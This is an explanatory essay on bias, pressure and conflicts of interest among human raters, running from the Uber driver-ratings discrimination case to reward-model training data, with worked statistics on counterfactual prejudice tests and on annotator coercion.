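They repeated the trial judge's example. Out of 100 white drivers and 100 Black drivers, Uber dismisses 5 from each group over ratings. It also dismisses 15 of the white drivers and 5 of the Black drivers for other reasons. Yet 50% of the dismissed Black drivers would answer yes to the survey, compared with 25% of the dismissed white drivers.

The respondents had also misunderstood the question. When the lawyer wrote again to those who had answered no, 51.7% of the people who replied said Uber hadn't dismissed them. The survey had therefore mixed current drivers with dismissed ones in unknown proportions. Some Hispanic drivers had apparently ticked "Other" because they didn't recognize themselves in "Latinx".

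Liu argued separately that Uber discriminated on purpose, because it kept using ratings while knowing that passengers could be prejudiced. Uber had once cited that possible prejudice as a reason for not allowing tips in its app. The Ninth Circuit replied that knowing a policy will hurt a group isn't the same as intending to hurt it.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, had supported Liu in its 2023 *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae*. It argued that a complaint needs only to make a racial gap plausible, and that research on customer bias, together with Uber's own worry about tips, was enough to do so. In its view, proof could wait until the court had ordered Uber to share its data. The EEOC warned that if courts demand the data at the start, many workers will never be able to bring a claim, because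 only the company has it.

The judges were right about the survey, which is nearly worthless as evidence. The EEOC's complaint is also fair, since a driver who needs Uber's data to sue can't get it without suing. No court examined Uber's ratings, so the decision doesn't show that they are free of prejudice. It also isn't a binding precedent. According to Cunningham-Parmeter, Uber doesn't record its drivers' race, so it can't easily check the ratings for prejudice itself. It could estimate race from names, as the restaurant researchers did.

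Cunningham-Parmeter proposes making an employer's liability depend on how much power it gives its customers. If software automatically dismisses any worker who falls below 4.5 stars, customers are in effect managers, and the company should be liable for their discrimination as it would be for a supervisor's. If ratings are only advice, as when a restaurant manager reads the scores before planning shifts, the company should be liable only if a biased rating motivated its decision. The proposal covers employees but not contractors. It also gives companies a reason to have a person approve each dismissal, which would do little to protect workers if that person approved everything the software suggested.

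His example is a customer who, over dozens of orders, gives women one star and men much better ratings for no objective reason. Someone that extreme is easy to find, but most prejudiced customers are not. Suppose a passenger has rated 10 white and 10 Black drivers, and gave five stars to 8 of the white drivers and 5 of the Black ones. If he gave those 13 five-star ratings without regard to race, a gap at least that large against Black drivers would still occur about 17% of the time. A platform that banned everyone with such a record would ban many people who had done nothing wrong. The gaps in the restaurant and home-services studies are far smaller, and the researchers could detect them only by pooling tens or hundreds of thousands of ratings. A platform can therefore learn whether its customer ratings are prejudiced as a whole, but for most customers it can't tell which individual ratings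 are.

### From rating people to rating text

Chatbot developers can isolate the effect of prejudice better than restaurants can. They can show the same answer to two groups of raters, change only the name of its supposed author, and see whether the ratings differ. Because the text is identical, a difference in friendliness can't explain the result, as it might in a restaurant. Developers can also repeat the test on thousands of answers, which is necessary because the restaurant data suggest that a prejudice too small to notice in any one person's ratings can still change the ranking.

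Deciding which features should not affect a rating is often harder for a text than for a worker. A driver's accent usually has nothing to do with how well she drives, but the dialect of an answer may matter, depending on the request. A rater who marks down slang in a formal letter may be judging the letter correctly, while one who marks it down in a casual chat may just dislike the people who talk that way.

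Switching to thumbs may also protect a reward model less than it protected the home-services workers. Suppose a reward model treats the chance of a thumbs-up as $1/(1+\exp(-r))$, where $r$ is the answer's score, and that a prejudice against some feature lowers $r$ by 0.2. An answer that would have received a thumbs-up from 95% of users now receives one from 94%. If a platform paid workers by their percentage, that drop would barely change their pay. But a reward model fitted to enough of those thumbs would recover the whole 0.2, and training would push the chatbot away from the feature. The same prejudice is easier to see in a direct comparison, where an answer with the disliked feature beats an equally good answer without it only 45% of the time.

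More ratings helped minority drivers because each new review gave passengers information about that driver. A reward model keeps no such record for each answer, so more ratings from people who share a prejudice only reinforce it. The chatbot then adapts, somewhat like the workers in Smit and Santos's model, and produces less of what the raters unfairly marked down.

*A Moment for Reflection* suggests that companies could also ask for comments before stars when customers rate an AI service, as a simple way to get better training data. In the experiment, commenting first reduced the effect of the order of events on ratings, which might help with long conversations that begin badly and end well. The experiment found no demographic bias to begin with, so it doesn't show that commenting first would make anyone less prejudiced.

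The legal argument applies least well to chatbot ratings, because Title VII protects workers and these raters are judging a chatbot's answers. When they are prejudiced, the harm usually falls on people who weren't being rated, such as users whose dialect the chatbot learns to avoid or groups it learns to describe with less respect. Those people may never know that a rating was involved. Tuttle's reasoning still gives developers a good moral rule, which is that customers' preferences don't excuse treating people worse because of their race or sex.

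## Telling prejudice from honest disagreement among raters of AI answers

When groups of raters score the same answers differently, a developer can't tell from the gap alone which group, if any, is prejudiced. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers on gender-related subjects. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. That gap could have arisen because the men overlooked insults, because the women read insults into harmless text, or because both saw the same thing but had different thresholds for calling it toxic.

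Knowing a rater's group also does little to predict that person's ratings. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) analyzes 139,184 harm ratings by 4,075 people. Age, gender and cultural values together explained about 1% of the variation, while other differences between individual raters explained about a fifth.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people born in 75 countries write their own prompts, often on controversial subjects, and score answers from 21 models. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia. Some of this variation is noise, since even random samples of 100 people produced quite different rankings, and some arose because people in different places asked about different things. But people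 also disagreed when they asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists. Among Americans, even the most popular model won no more than 45% of the time when it was one of the options. Such differences are normal, and most are not caused by prejudice.

### Beliefs behind toxicity ratings

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) measured what raters believed as well as who they were. In the study, 641 Americans rated 15 social media posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English (a dialect common among Black Americans), and five contained swearing. The raters also completed a scale of racist beliefs, which measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

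Raters who scored higher on the scale tended to find the anti-Black posts less racist, with a correlation of −0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation in those ratings. They also tended to find the AAE posts more racist, even though these were about things like sneakers and a home studio, but that correlation was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. White and Black raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts, so checking the raters' race would have revealed little.

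Someone who thinks racism is rare will naturally call fewer posts racist, so the larger correlation shows only that beliefs and ratings go together, not which raters are right. To say that a rater is wrong about a post, a developer has to judge the post itself, which is easy with "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference" and harder with borderline posts.

In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters for each post. Conservatives found the posts in African American English (AAE) more offensive than liberals did, but those posts could include swearing. In the 15-post study, conservatives also found swearing more offensive, but politics didn't predict how offensive people found the AAE posts, which were chosen to be free of swearing. Some of what looks like hostility to a dialect may therefore be dislike of swearing.

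### Changing one feature and nothing else

A developer could tell prejudice from honest disagreement by putting the same swearing into answers in two dialects and seeing whether the ratings differ. The same test works for answers that differ only in a name or in the group they mention. The developer should randomly assign the two versions to different raters, so that nobody sees both and guesses the purpose.

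Haverals and Martin (2025) ran such a test on 556 people in *The human-authorship halo*. Participants read two passages, one by the writer Raymond Queneau and one by GPT-4, and chose the one that better matched a given style, such as a sonnet or Cockney slang. When the authorship labels were correct, people chose GPT-4's passage 47.8% of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels, people chose GPT-4's passage 61.5% of the time. The texts hadn't changed, so the labels account for the 13.7-point difference. Thirteen AI models given the same task shifted by 34.3 points, so replacing human raters with AI raters could make this bias worse.

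The same design works for prejudice against a group. Suppose a chatbot explains how to get a permit for a street festival. In one version the user is organizing it for a church and in the other for a mosque, but the advice is identical. The developer prepares 1,000 such pairs on various subjects and collects one pass-or-fail rating for each version. The church versions pass 82% of the time and the mosque versions 77%. The margin of error on the five-point gap is

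$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.82\times0.18}{1000}+\frac{0.77\times0.23}{1000}} \approx 0.035$$

or 3.5 points, so the true gap probably lies between 1.5 and 8.5 points. With only 100 pairs, the margin would be 11 points and the same gap could easily be chance.

To decide on the number of pairs beforehand, the developer can use a standard formula. If the two versions' true pass rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of pairs that gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap is about

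$$n = \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

For 82% and 77%, the formula gives about 1,020 pairs. A ten-point gap would need about 270 pairs and a two-point gap about 6,000. The formula assumes that the ratings are independent, so if 20 people supply most of them, the developer needs more raters as well as more pairs. Finding out whether one group of raters has a gap five points larger than another's takes about 2,000 pairs rated by each group.

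The test shows that a feature affects ratings, but not whether it should. In *Finding A Voice* (2025), text chatbots that wrote in African American English (AAE) did no better than chatbots that wrote in standard English, even among AAE speakers. A rater who prefers the standard version may dislike a company's software imitating a dialect. The developer should have AAE speakers rate the pairs too. If they prefer the standard version as strongly as other raters do, hostility to people who speak the dialect becomes a less likely explanation.

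Changing the target of an insult raises a similar problem. A rater may find a remark about Black doctors worse than the same remark about white doctors because she thinks insults do more harm to people who already face discrimination. Many people hold that moral view without prejudice. Comparing Black doctors with Jewish doctors would be a better test, since both groups face discrimination, though their histories differ.

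### Running the test on reward models

Reward models are easier to test than human raters, because scoring thousands of pairs is cheap and fatigue doesn't affect the scores. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used software to rewrite the prompts and answers in African American English. On the rewritten text, the models picked the better answer four percentage points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. All 17 also scored the standard English answers higher than the rewritten versions.

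This is weaker evidence of bias against the dialect than it seems, because the results changed when people had written both versions. On 2,365 such pairs, six models favored standard English, nine favored AAE and two showed no clear preference. AAE speakers had rated the output of one of the rewriting tools only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the reward models may have been penalizing awkward text. The human-written pairs were an imperfect test too, since they were mostly social media posts and the models had to score them without a prompt.

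Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, changed the dialect of the question and kept the answer identical. For eight of ten reward models, the average score differed between dialects. Pooled across models, the scores favored standard English for algorithm problems and African American English for logic and planning, though the effects were small. Dialect seems to affect reward models in a direction that depends on the task, so a developer could not correct for it with one number.

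A biased reward model does not prove that its raters were equally biased. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models on pairs of answers altered in style and found that the models often relied on stylistic features more heavily than people did. Developers should therefore test both the raters and the reward model for bias.

Another kind of audit measures whose opinions a reward model shares. For *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), Elle compared seven reward models' scores for possible answers to survey questions with the answers that 60 groups of Americans had given. The same groups tended to rank high or low across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The closest matches were people from the South with less formal education. This is surprising because *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites many studies in which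 chatbots leaned left, though those studies examined different systems with different questions. A reward model can share one group's opinions without being prejudiced against another group, so an audit of opinions can't replace a test that holds the content fixed.

### Raters who see harm that others miss

The minority is sometimes right because it knows more. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, argue that a targeted group's view may deserve priority in judging whether a post is toxic. Its members may understand the language better, and they bear more of the harm if a toxic post gets through. Gupta and colleagues also cite research in which people with negative beliefs about a group were less likely to label speech against it hateful.

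*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) introduces a dataset of ratings of AI-generated images. Black raters agreed with policy raters about which images were biased more closely than other raters did, which makes it harder to dismiss the Black raters as oversensitive. But the researchers didn't record the policy raters' backgrounds, so they couldn't tell whether the agreement came from expert knowledge or shared experience.

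Even when a group's ratings get priority, its members may disagree. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) reports that members of the same community differ in their attitudes toward reclaimed language, such as slurs they use among themselves. Among the Black raters in Ali and colleagues' study, agreement on toxicity was 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so one Black rater's judgment is a poor substitute for the group's. Agreement among white raters was 0.35.

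Raters may disagree because some know more or because some have more at stake, and these call for different responses. If only some raters recognize a phrase as a coded insult, the developer can explain it to the others and ask them to rate the post again. Those who change their ratings didn't know what the phrase meant. If others understand the insult and still find the post acceptable, they disagree about how much harm is too much, and more information won't resolve that. The developer then has to return to the question of who should decide.

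Small panels often miss such knowledge. If 10% of raters would recognize the phrase, a panel of three has a 27% chance of including one of them, while a panel of ten has a 65% chance. When one of three raters objects, *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) points out that she may have misread the post. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, simulated different ways to spend a rating budget and concluded that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten raters per item.

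### Political and religious differences

Suppose a religious rater marks down an answer that helps an unmarried couple find an apartment together. The developer could show similar raters one version about a man and a woman and another about two men. If they mark both down equally, they are probably applying a rule about marriage. If they mark down only the version about two men, the couple's sexual orientation is affecting the rating.

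These raters may reply that their religion treats the two couples differently and that they are being sincere. That may be true, but if the developer asked whether the advice was accurate, their belief doesn't answer the question. If the developer instead asked a public panel how a chatbot should discuss relationships, dropping these raters would silence honest participants who answered what they were asked. The developer can still rule out votes for unequal treatment in advance, as long as it says so openly.

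Screening raters by their beliefs instead would be a mistake. In Sap and colleagues' study, conservatives also rated the anti-Black posts less racist, so a cutoff on the racism scale would probably remove more conservatives than liberals. It would also discard the excluded raters' judgments on subjects unrelated to race, whereas a developer who tests the ratings can remove less.

### Prejudice that looks like agreement

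Checks based on disagreement can't detect a prejudice that nearly all raters share. If every rater marks down the mosque versions, for example, the raters will agree. The changed-feature test can detect such a prejudice because it compares versions of a text rather than raters. Someone must first think of the feature, so it helps to ask people from groups that might be affected what to vary.

Averages can hide the same problem. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting 100 Americans choose one model for everybody. When all 100 were white, their choice suited the whole population slightly better on average than the choice made by a representative group of 100, but it suited nonwhite people worse.

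### Whether to keep disagreement or overrule it

*The Consensus Trap* (2026) criticizes developers for treating disagreement as noise when it is "a vital signal". The best argument for this view is that most disagreement has a sensible cause. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people had compared the same AI answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. On 11% and 15% of the pairs, some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. When the researchers examined samples by hand, they traced more than 75% of the disagreements to matters such as length, format or an unclear request. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% of the cases in one dataset and 24% in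 the other. Yet standard reward models predicted nearly as clear a winner for disputed pairs as for pairs on which people agreed, so a chatbot trained on such rewards learns to satisfy one side.

Ali and colleagues trained models on the same toxicity ratings combined in different ways. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than taking a majority vote. Averaging the ratings did almost as well, so the benefit may come as much from keeping degrees of opinion as from keeping dissenting ratings. Using only unanimous ratings did worst, but this left much less data because raters disagreed on about 85% of the pairs. Another language model scored the toxicity, and a lower score doesn't show that the trained model respects minority views.

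The argument for overruling some raters is that if every difference counts as a valid perspective, no rating can be wrong, and the developer has to train on the label of a rater who called a post about sneakers racist because of its dialect. This harms people who write in that dialect and had no part in the rating. Even *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026), which recommends keeping each person's original labels, accepts that careless work and misread instructions are real problems that someone has to investigate. Kirk and colleagues, who collected PRISM to include more voices, likewise ask whether there are limits to "legitimate" feedback.

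Anyone who wants to overrule a rater should have to show why. It isn't enough that other raters disagreed with her, since she may be the only one who recognized an insult in the answer. It is a good reason if her rating rests on a false factual belief, or if a test shows that raters like her change their ratings when only an irrelevant feature of the answer changes. The developer should keep the original labels in either case, because it can discount a bad rating later but can't recover an honest objection if it kept only the average.

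## Checking for pressure on the rater

A rater can know the subject, hold no prejudice and still submit an answer she doesn't believe, because she would lose something by answering honestly. The contract worker who picks his company's model to keep his shifts is in this position. Many other raters are under pressure that doesn't change their answers. Someone may take the job only because her rent is due and still rate every answer as she sees it. Her situation may be unfair, but her labels are as good as anyone's. A developer therefore has to find out whether the pressure only makes a rater do the work or also pushes her toward a particular verdict.

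### Labeling in Finnish prisons

Metroc, a Finnish company that sells data about construction projects, has prisoners label text to train its software by answering simple questions, such as whether a text is about granting a building permit. Taylor (2023) reports in *Long hours and low wages* that they earn €1.54 an hour. They work three-hour shifts with no targets or quotas, according to Tech Newsday's *Prisoners in Finland train AI for construction companies* (2023). A shift at that rate comes to €4.62, which matches the daily pay that a prisoner nicknamed Robin reported to Min in *Prisoners in Finland are being employed as data labellers to improve accuracy*.

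The Prison and Probation Service of Finland argues for the scheme in *University of Helsinki starts research on prisoners train artificial intelligence*. It says labeling develops digital skills, reading comprehension and concentration, which many prisoners lack. The work also suits people who can't do physical work or can't join a group for security reasons, and it pays the same allowance as other prison work. An official told Min that comparing this pay with outside wages is misleading, because prisoners don't pay for food or housing. OnLabor, a labor-law blog, says the arrangement may be exploitative. Metroc does get native Finnish speakers very cheaply in a country where hiring them is expensive.

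The labels could be sound even if the critics are right about the pay. Nobody in the prison has a stake in whether a text is about a building permit, and without quotas there is little reason to rush. Boredom is probably a bigger threat to quality, and repeating some items would reveal it. A developer may still refuse to buy prison labels because it thinks the pay is wrong, but it should give that as its reason rather than claim the data is bad.

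The labels would be much less trustworthy if prisoners were rating a chatbot's answers about prison conditions and the guards could read the ratings. Even if the pay and hours were the same, one of the two verdicts would be dangerous for the prisoners to give.

### What courts do with coerced confessions

Courts have long had to decide what to do with statements that may well be true but were obtained by threats. In the case behind the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rogers v. Richmond* (1961), police in New Haven, Connecticut, questioned a man named Rogers from 2 p.m. to 8 p.m. about a killing, and he denied it. An assistant chief then pretended to phone officers and tell them to be ready to bring in Rogers's wife. About an hour later, the assistant chief indicated that he was about to have her taken into custody, and Rogers confessed.

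The trial judge let the jury hear the confession, partly because he thought the trick had no tendency to produce a false one. Tests also tended to link a gun found on Rogers to the killing. The Supreme Court still reversed the decision. Justice Frankfurter wrote that courts exclude involuntary confessions because of the methods used to get them, not because they are likely to be false. Some of these confessions had proved untrustworthy, but in many cases other evidence left little doubt that the confession was true. The trial judge should have asked whether the police had overborne Rogers's will, "with complete disregard of whether or not petitioner in fact spoke the truth."

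In England and Wales, the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984* treats the two grounds separately. A court must exclude a confession that the police may have obtained by oppression, which includes violence and threats of violence. It must also exclude one that may have resulted from anything said or done that was likely to make a confession unreliable. Both rules apply even though the confession may be true.

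A developer can refuse a coerced label on the same two grounds, that it may be wrong and that using it may reward whoever made the threat. The second ground is weaker for labels than for confessions, because Frankfurter was protecting an accused person from the state, and nobody uses a rater's label to convict the rater. The second ground is strongest when the developer or its contractor made the threat, or when the raters were supposed to be deciding on the public's behalf. If a developer buys an old dataset and learns that a defunct company bullied its staff, the main question is whether the labels are accurate.

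Under the English rule on reliability, a court considers whether the circumstances were likely to make *any* confession unreliable, so it doesn't need to know whether the particular confession is false. A developer could likewise judge raters' working conditions without knowing the right answer to each item. Once someone raises the issue in court, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that it didn't obtain the confession improperly. That standard is too high for buying data, but the company that runs the workplace should similarly bear the burden of showing how it treats raters who give unwelcome answers, because it has the records and the raters may be afraid to complain.

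The Act also lets courts hear about facts that investigators discovered through an excluded confession. Similarly, suppose a frightened worker's label leads a developer to ask a pharmacist about two medicines, and she looks them up and confirms that the label is right. The developer can use the pharmacist's finding and still discard the worker's label.

### Deadlines and the fear of losing work

Most of the evidence about pressure on raters comes from journalists and unions. In September 2025 the Guardian published interviews with ten people who rated answers from Google's Gemini. They described time limits cut from 30 minutes a task to 15. Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google’s AI Is Being Trained by an Army* summarizes other findings from the investigation. One rater said she had to work faster while handling information about chemotherapy for bladder cancer, and pictured a patient searching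 for what she was editing. Many raters also had to keep up with rapidly changing guidelines. OSnews quotes an earlier Bloomberg report, from 2023, about deadlines as short as three minutes.

A short deadline can change a rater's verdict even though it doesn't directly favor either answer. Suppose an answer makes six factual claims, one of them false, and each takes four minutes to check. A rater with 30 minutes can check all six. With 15 minutes she can finish only three, so she has a 50% chance of missing the false one. If she misses it, she will probably judge the answer by how clear and confident it is, which is much the same effect as if her employer had told her to reward confidence.

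*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, covered 160 data workers in the United States. Among those whose tasks came with an estimated time, more than half thought the estimate was often too short to do the task accurately. And 87% said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. The survey was distributed through social media and workers' networks, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. The results show that these problems exist at several companies, but not how common they are among all raters.

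Fear of losing work is harder to connect to particular labels. Fortune (2025) reported on a labor complaint involving GlobalLogic, the contractor that supplied many of Google's raters. Levario, a team leader, had circulated a union survey about pay and conditions, and said the company then introduced a new policy on "social spaces". He told Fortune that workers who push for better conditions are "intimidated or fired". Later that year, GlobalLogic reportedly dismissed more than 200 workers who had sought better pay and tried to unionize (Outlook Business, *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*).

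These disputes were about pay and organizing, and nobody involved said the company punished a rater for preferring the wrong answer. Still, a rater who has seen colleagues lose their jobs for speaking up has some reason to be careful about what else she says, including in her comments on ratings.

Raters also face this insecurity in better-paid work. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026) follows Katya, a writer who trained chatbots for the data company Mercor. She used a false name because she feared retaliation. Mercor required her to install monitoring software, and her first project paused two days after she started and was then canceled. The next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, with an introductory meeting 45 minutes after she signed. The job was to judge conversations between a chatbot and its users, including whether the chatbot's tone was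 appropriate. She had just lost a project without warning, so she accepted and worked until she had to sleep. None of this pushed her toward a particular verdict, but someone that tired probably judges tone less carefully.

*The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers, describes workers, especially in poorer countries, who suppress their own view and guess what the requester wants because they might otherwise not get paid. It also cites research in which volunteers were often more accurate than paid workers on specialized subjects. Volunteers tend to choose subjects they already know and care about, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pressure.

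### When one rater gives way to another

Pressure can also come from a colleague. Some of the Gemini raters had to attend "consensus" meetings when their ratings differed, and one told the Guardian that the more domineering person bullied the other into changing answers. Tangermann reports that Google gave its usual reply, that the ratings measure its systems but don't directly change them. If so, the meetings distorted Google's measurements rather than its training data, but they could still mislead Google about which version of Gemini is better.

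The loss is easy to calculate. Suppose two raters each choose the right answer 70% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. In 100 comparisons, both will be right in about 49 (0.7 × 0.7) and both wrong in about 9 (0.3 × 0.3). When they agree, the odds that they are right are therefore

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.7}{0.3 \times 0.3} \approx 5.4 \text{ to } 1$$

If the second rater copies the first, they always agree, but the odds are only 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 to 1. Five raters who judge independently and agree give odds of about 69 to 1, while five who follow the same supervisor still give 2.3 to 1.

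Bullying raters into agreement at a meeting has the same result. In the other 42 comparisons, one rater is right and the other is wrong. If the more forceful rater always wins but is no more accurate than her colleague, the pair chooses the right answer in only 21 of them. The pair then submits 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, again a ratio of 2.3 to 1. But the agreement rate has risen from 58% to 100%, so a manager who uses agreement to measure quality would think the meetings had improved it.

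Discussion can also help. If the person who is right wins 32 of the 42 disagreements because she can point to a source or a mistake, the pair gets 81 answers right. *The Consensus Trap* reports that structured discussion can improve accuracy, and cites work in conflict zones where people disagreed about hate speech up to 71% of the time and needed local experts to explain the context.

A developer can get both independent ratings and the benefits of discussion by recording each person's rating before the meeting and again afterward, with a reason for any change. It can then check, on questions with known answers, whether people who change their ratings usually go from wrong to right. If the same person wins nearly every argument but is right in only half of them, the meetings are producing agreement without making the ratings more accurate.

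### Labels that come from the client

A worker who already assumes that the customer is right will defer without being threatened. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks at two companies that label images for clients, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia, and interviewed 24 annotators, managers and engineers. The Buenos Aires company recruited mainly young people from very poor neighborhoods, and the Sofia company recruited refugees and migrants from the Middle East.

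For one project in Sofia, a client wanted annotators to label the sex, age group and "ethnicity" of every person in a collection of face photographs, with seven choices for the last: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. The researchers asked how anyone could distinguish these groups in a photograph, or tell whether a woman was over 65. The annotator who managed the project was surprised by the question and said everything was clear. The founder explained that when staff were unsure, they asked the client, and "we usually obey everything that they say".

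In Buenos Aires, a prospective client let the annotators invent their own categories for vehicles at a gas station, which made them uneasy. They debated whether an SUV was a car, and a quality analyst said they tried to guess what the client would value most. Another worker recalled being certain of her interpretation on one project until the client rejected it, and she concluded that she had been wrong all along.

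Miceli and colleagues argue that an annotator's apparent opinion is often the client's, and that annotators rarely feel it is imposed on them. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about task instructions and the scores companies use to measure workers' "accuracy".

There is nothing wrong with raters following the client when the client wants them to apply its own view. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that OpenAI gives the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers guides that describe an excellent response. One guide asks for answers that are accurate, clear and "appropriately warm". A contractor who prefers a cold answer can reasonably put her taste aside. The annotators in Argentina also found clear instructions a relief.

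It is a mistake to present labels that follow a client's instructions as independent evidence. If a client defines seven ethnicities and every annotator uses them, their agreement shows that they followed the instructions, not that people naturally fall into those seven groups or that anyone can identify the groups from a photograph.

Miceli and colleagues studied only two workplaces closely, and sorting photographs differs from comparing a chatbot's answers. A language barrier also hampered some interviews in Sofia. But their finding is a problem for any developer who plans to detect pressure by asking raters whether they feel any, because these annotators would mostly have answered no.

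### Preferences shaped by poor options

Pressure can work even more slowly, over a whole life. The philosopher Jon Elster compared adaptive preferences to the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Martha Nussbaum worried in particular about women who accept hunger or mistreatment as normal because nobody ever offered them anything better. Nobody has to threaten such a woman to influence her rating, since she has already learned not to want more.

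Suppose a chatbot writes a minority language badly, and its speakers give it five stars because every other program is worse. A developer who assumes the ratings measure quality will conclude that the language needs no more work. In the prison scheme, an official told Min that most prisoners who tried labeling wanted to continue, but that is weak evidence about the job if the alternative is more time in a cell. *The Consensus Trap* mentions women in ride-hailing and delivery work who put up with harassment because objecting could lower their ratings, so a platform that counted complaints would overestimate their safety.

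There is a strong objection to discounting these judgments. The speakers of the minority language have already had worse software than everyone else. If the developer ignores their ratings because hardship has distorted them, it disadvantages these speakers a second time, and people who have always had good software end up deciding what they should want. Serene Khader, another philosopher, has argued that people in bad circumstances often make sensible trade-offs among the options they have, and that outsiders should work out improvements with them instead of treating them as incapable of choosing.

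The objection seems right about removing people's ratings, but a developer can accept it without believing that five stars means the chatbot is good. The developer can show the same speakers a fluent answer next to the clumsy one. If their rating of the clumsy answer falls from five stars to two, they have corrected the low expectation themselves. If it doesn't fall, the developer may have misjudged what they care about, or one good example may not be enough to change a habit of expecting poor service. In either case, the developer should ask them more questions before overruling them.

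Complaints need less suspicion than praise here. Someone who expects very little and still calls an answer unacceptable has probably found a serious fault.

### Testing for pressure

A developer should start with the workplace rules and check how choosing A or B would affect a rater's pay, hours and access to future tasks. If the consequences differ for reasons unrelated to quality, the rater is under pressure even if no manager has threatened her. The developer should look especially closely at rejected work, because a contractor that refuses to pay for minority answers teaches its raters to predict the majority.

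Asking raters directly is less reliable. Robin's answers about the Finnish scheme reached Min through the prison service, which also translated them. The answers may be honest, and they include some criticism, but a prisoner with a serious grievance might not have sent it that way.

An experiment can detect pressure that raters don't report. The developer randomly divides a set of comparisons between its own model and a rival's into two halves. Raters judge one half under their usual supervisor, and similar raters judge the other half for an outside organization that guarantees their pay and hides their names from their employer. Suppose the developer's model wins 70% of 400 comparisons under the usual supervisor and 55% of 400 for the outside organization. The margin of error on the 15-point difference is about 6.6 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The same design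 can test the effect of deadlines by giving some raters 15 minutes and others 30.

This check is better at detecting fear than habit. A rater who has spent years guessing what clients want may keep doing so when no client is watching. To test for this, the developer can include some raters who have never worked for the contractor and have read only the question. If they disagree with the experienced raters about what is in a photograph, the developer should read the client's instructions next.

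## Checking whether the rater has a stake in the outcome

A rater may have her own reasons to want a particular verdict, even if nobody is threatening her. Suppose an employee of an AI company compares its model with a rival's, a drug maker's sales representative checks a chatbot's answer about the side effects of a weight-loss drug, and a patient who takes the drug says whether the answer addressed her worries. All three have a stake in the outcome, meaning they gain or lose by it, but it would be strange to exclude the patient's judgment for that reason.

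### Judging your own case and having a say

Under a legal maxim with roots in Roman law, nobody should judge their own case. Rawls's condition that a judge have nothing to gain rests on the same idea. In 1852 the House of Lords applied the maxim to Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor, who had decided a case brought by a canal company in which he owned shares. The Lords disqualified him even though nobody suggested that the shares had swayed him.

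Many democratic theorists hold something close to the opposite, that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Warren's *The All Affected Interests Principle* (2017) traces the principle's appeal to the basic intuition that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) defends a very broad version. His *Democratically Binding* (2011) restates it as giving the vote to everyone who will probably feel the effects of "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda". A narrower version risks being circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are. Goodin accepts that his version leads to a worldwide electorate.

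Goodin argues that letting in people with no stake does no harm. If they vote purely on their interests and have none, they will vote at random and make no difference. This is less true of a reward model, because random ratings shrink the gaps between scores. People with no stake may also have prejudices, and then their votes aren't random. Goodin acknowledges a similar worry about expatriates who can still vote in a country they have left.

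The two principles conflict much less once a developer separates the questions it is asking. Whether the weight-loss drug causes gallstones doesn't depend on what anyone wants, so the sales representative's commission gives him a reason to misreport the answer and doesn't entitle his answer to extra weight. Whether the chatbot dealt with patients' worries depends on the patients, and someone without the illness could only guess. Patients, doctors and the company's employees may all vote in their own interest on whether chatbots should discuss unapproved uses of the drug at all, because everyone else can do the same.

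Even on questions of fact, a stake in the outcome isn't always a good enough reason to exclude someone. English courts once refused to hear any witness with an interest in the case. According to Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, an MP recalled in 1865 that an interest of "a single shilling" had been enough to exclude a witness, and that the rule had caused an injustice almost every day. The *Evidence Act, 1843*, ended this rule. Courts now generally let a witness with a stake testify and leave the jury to decide how much to believe.

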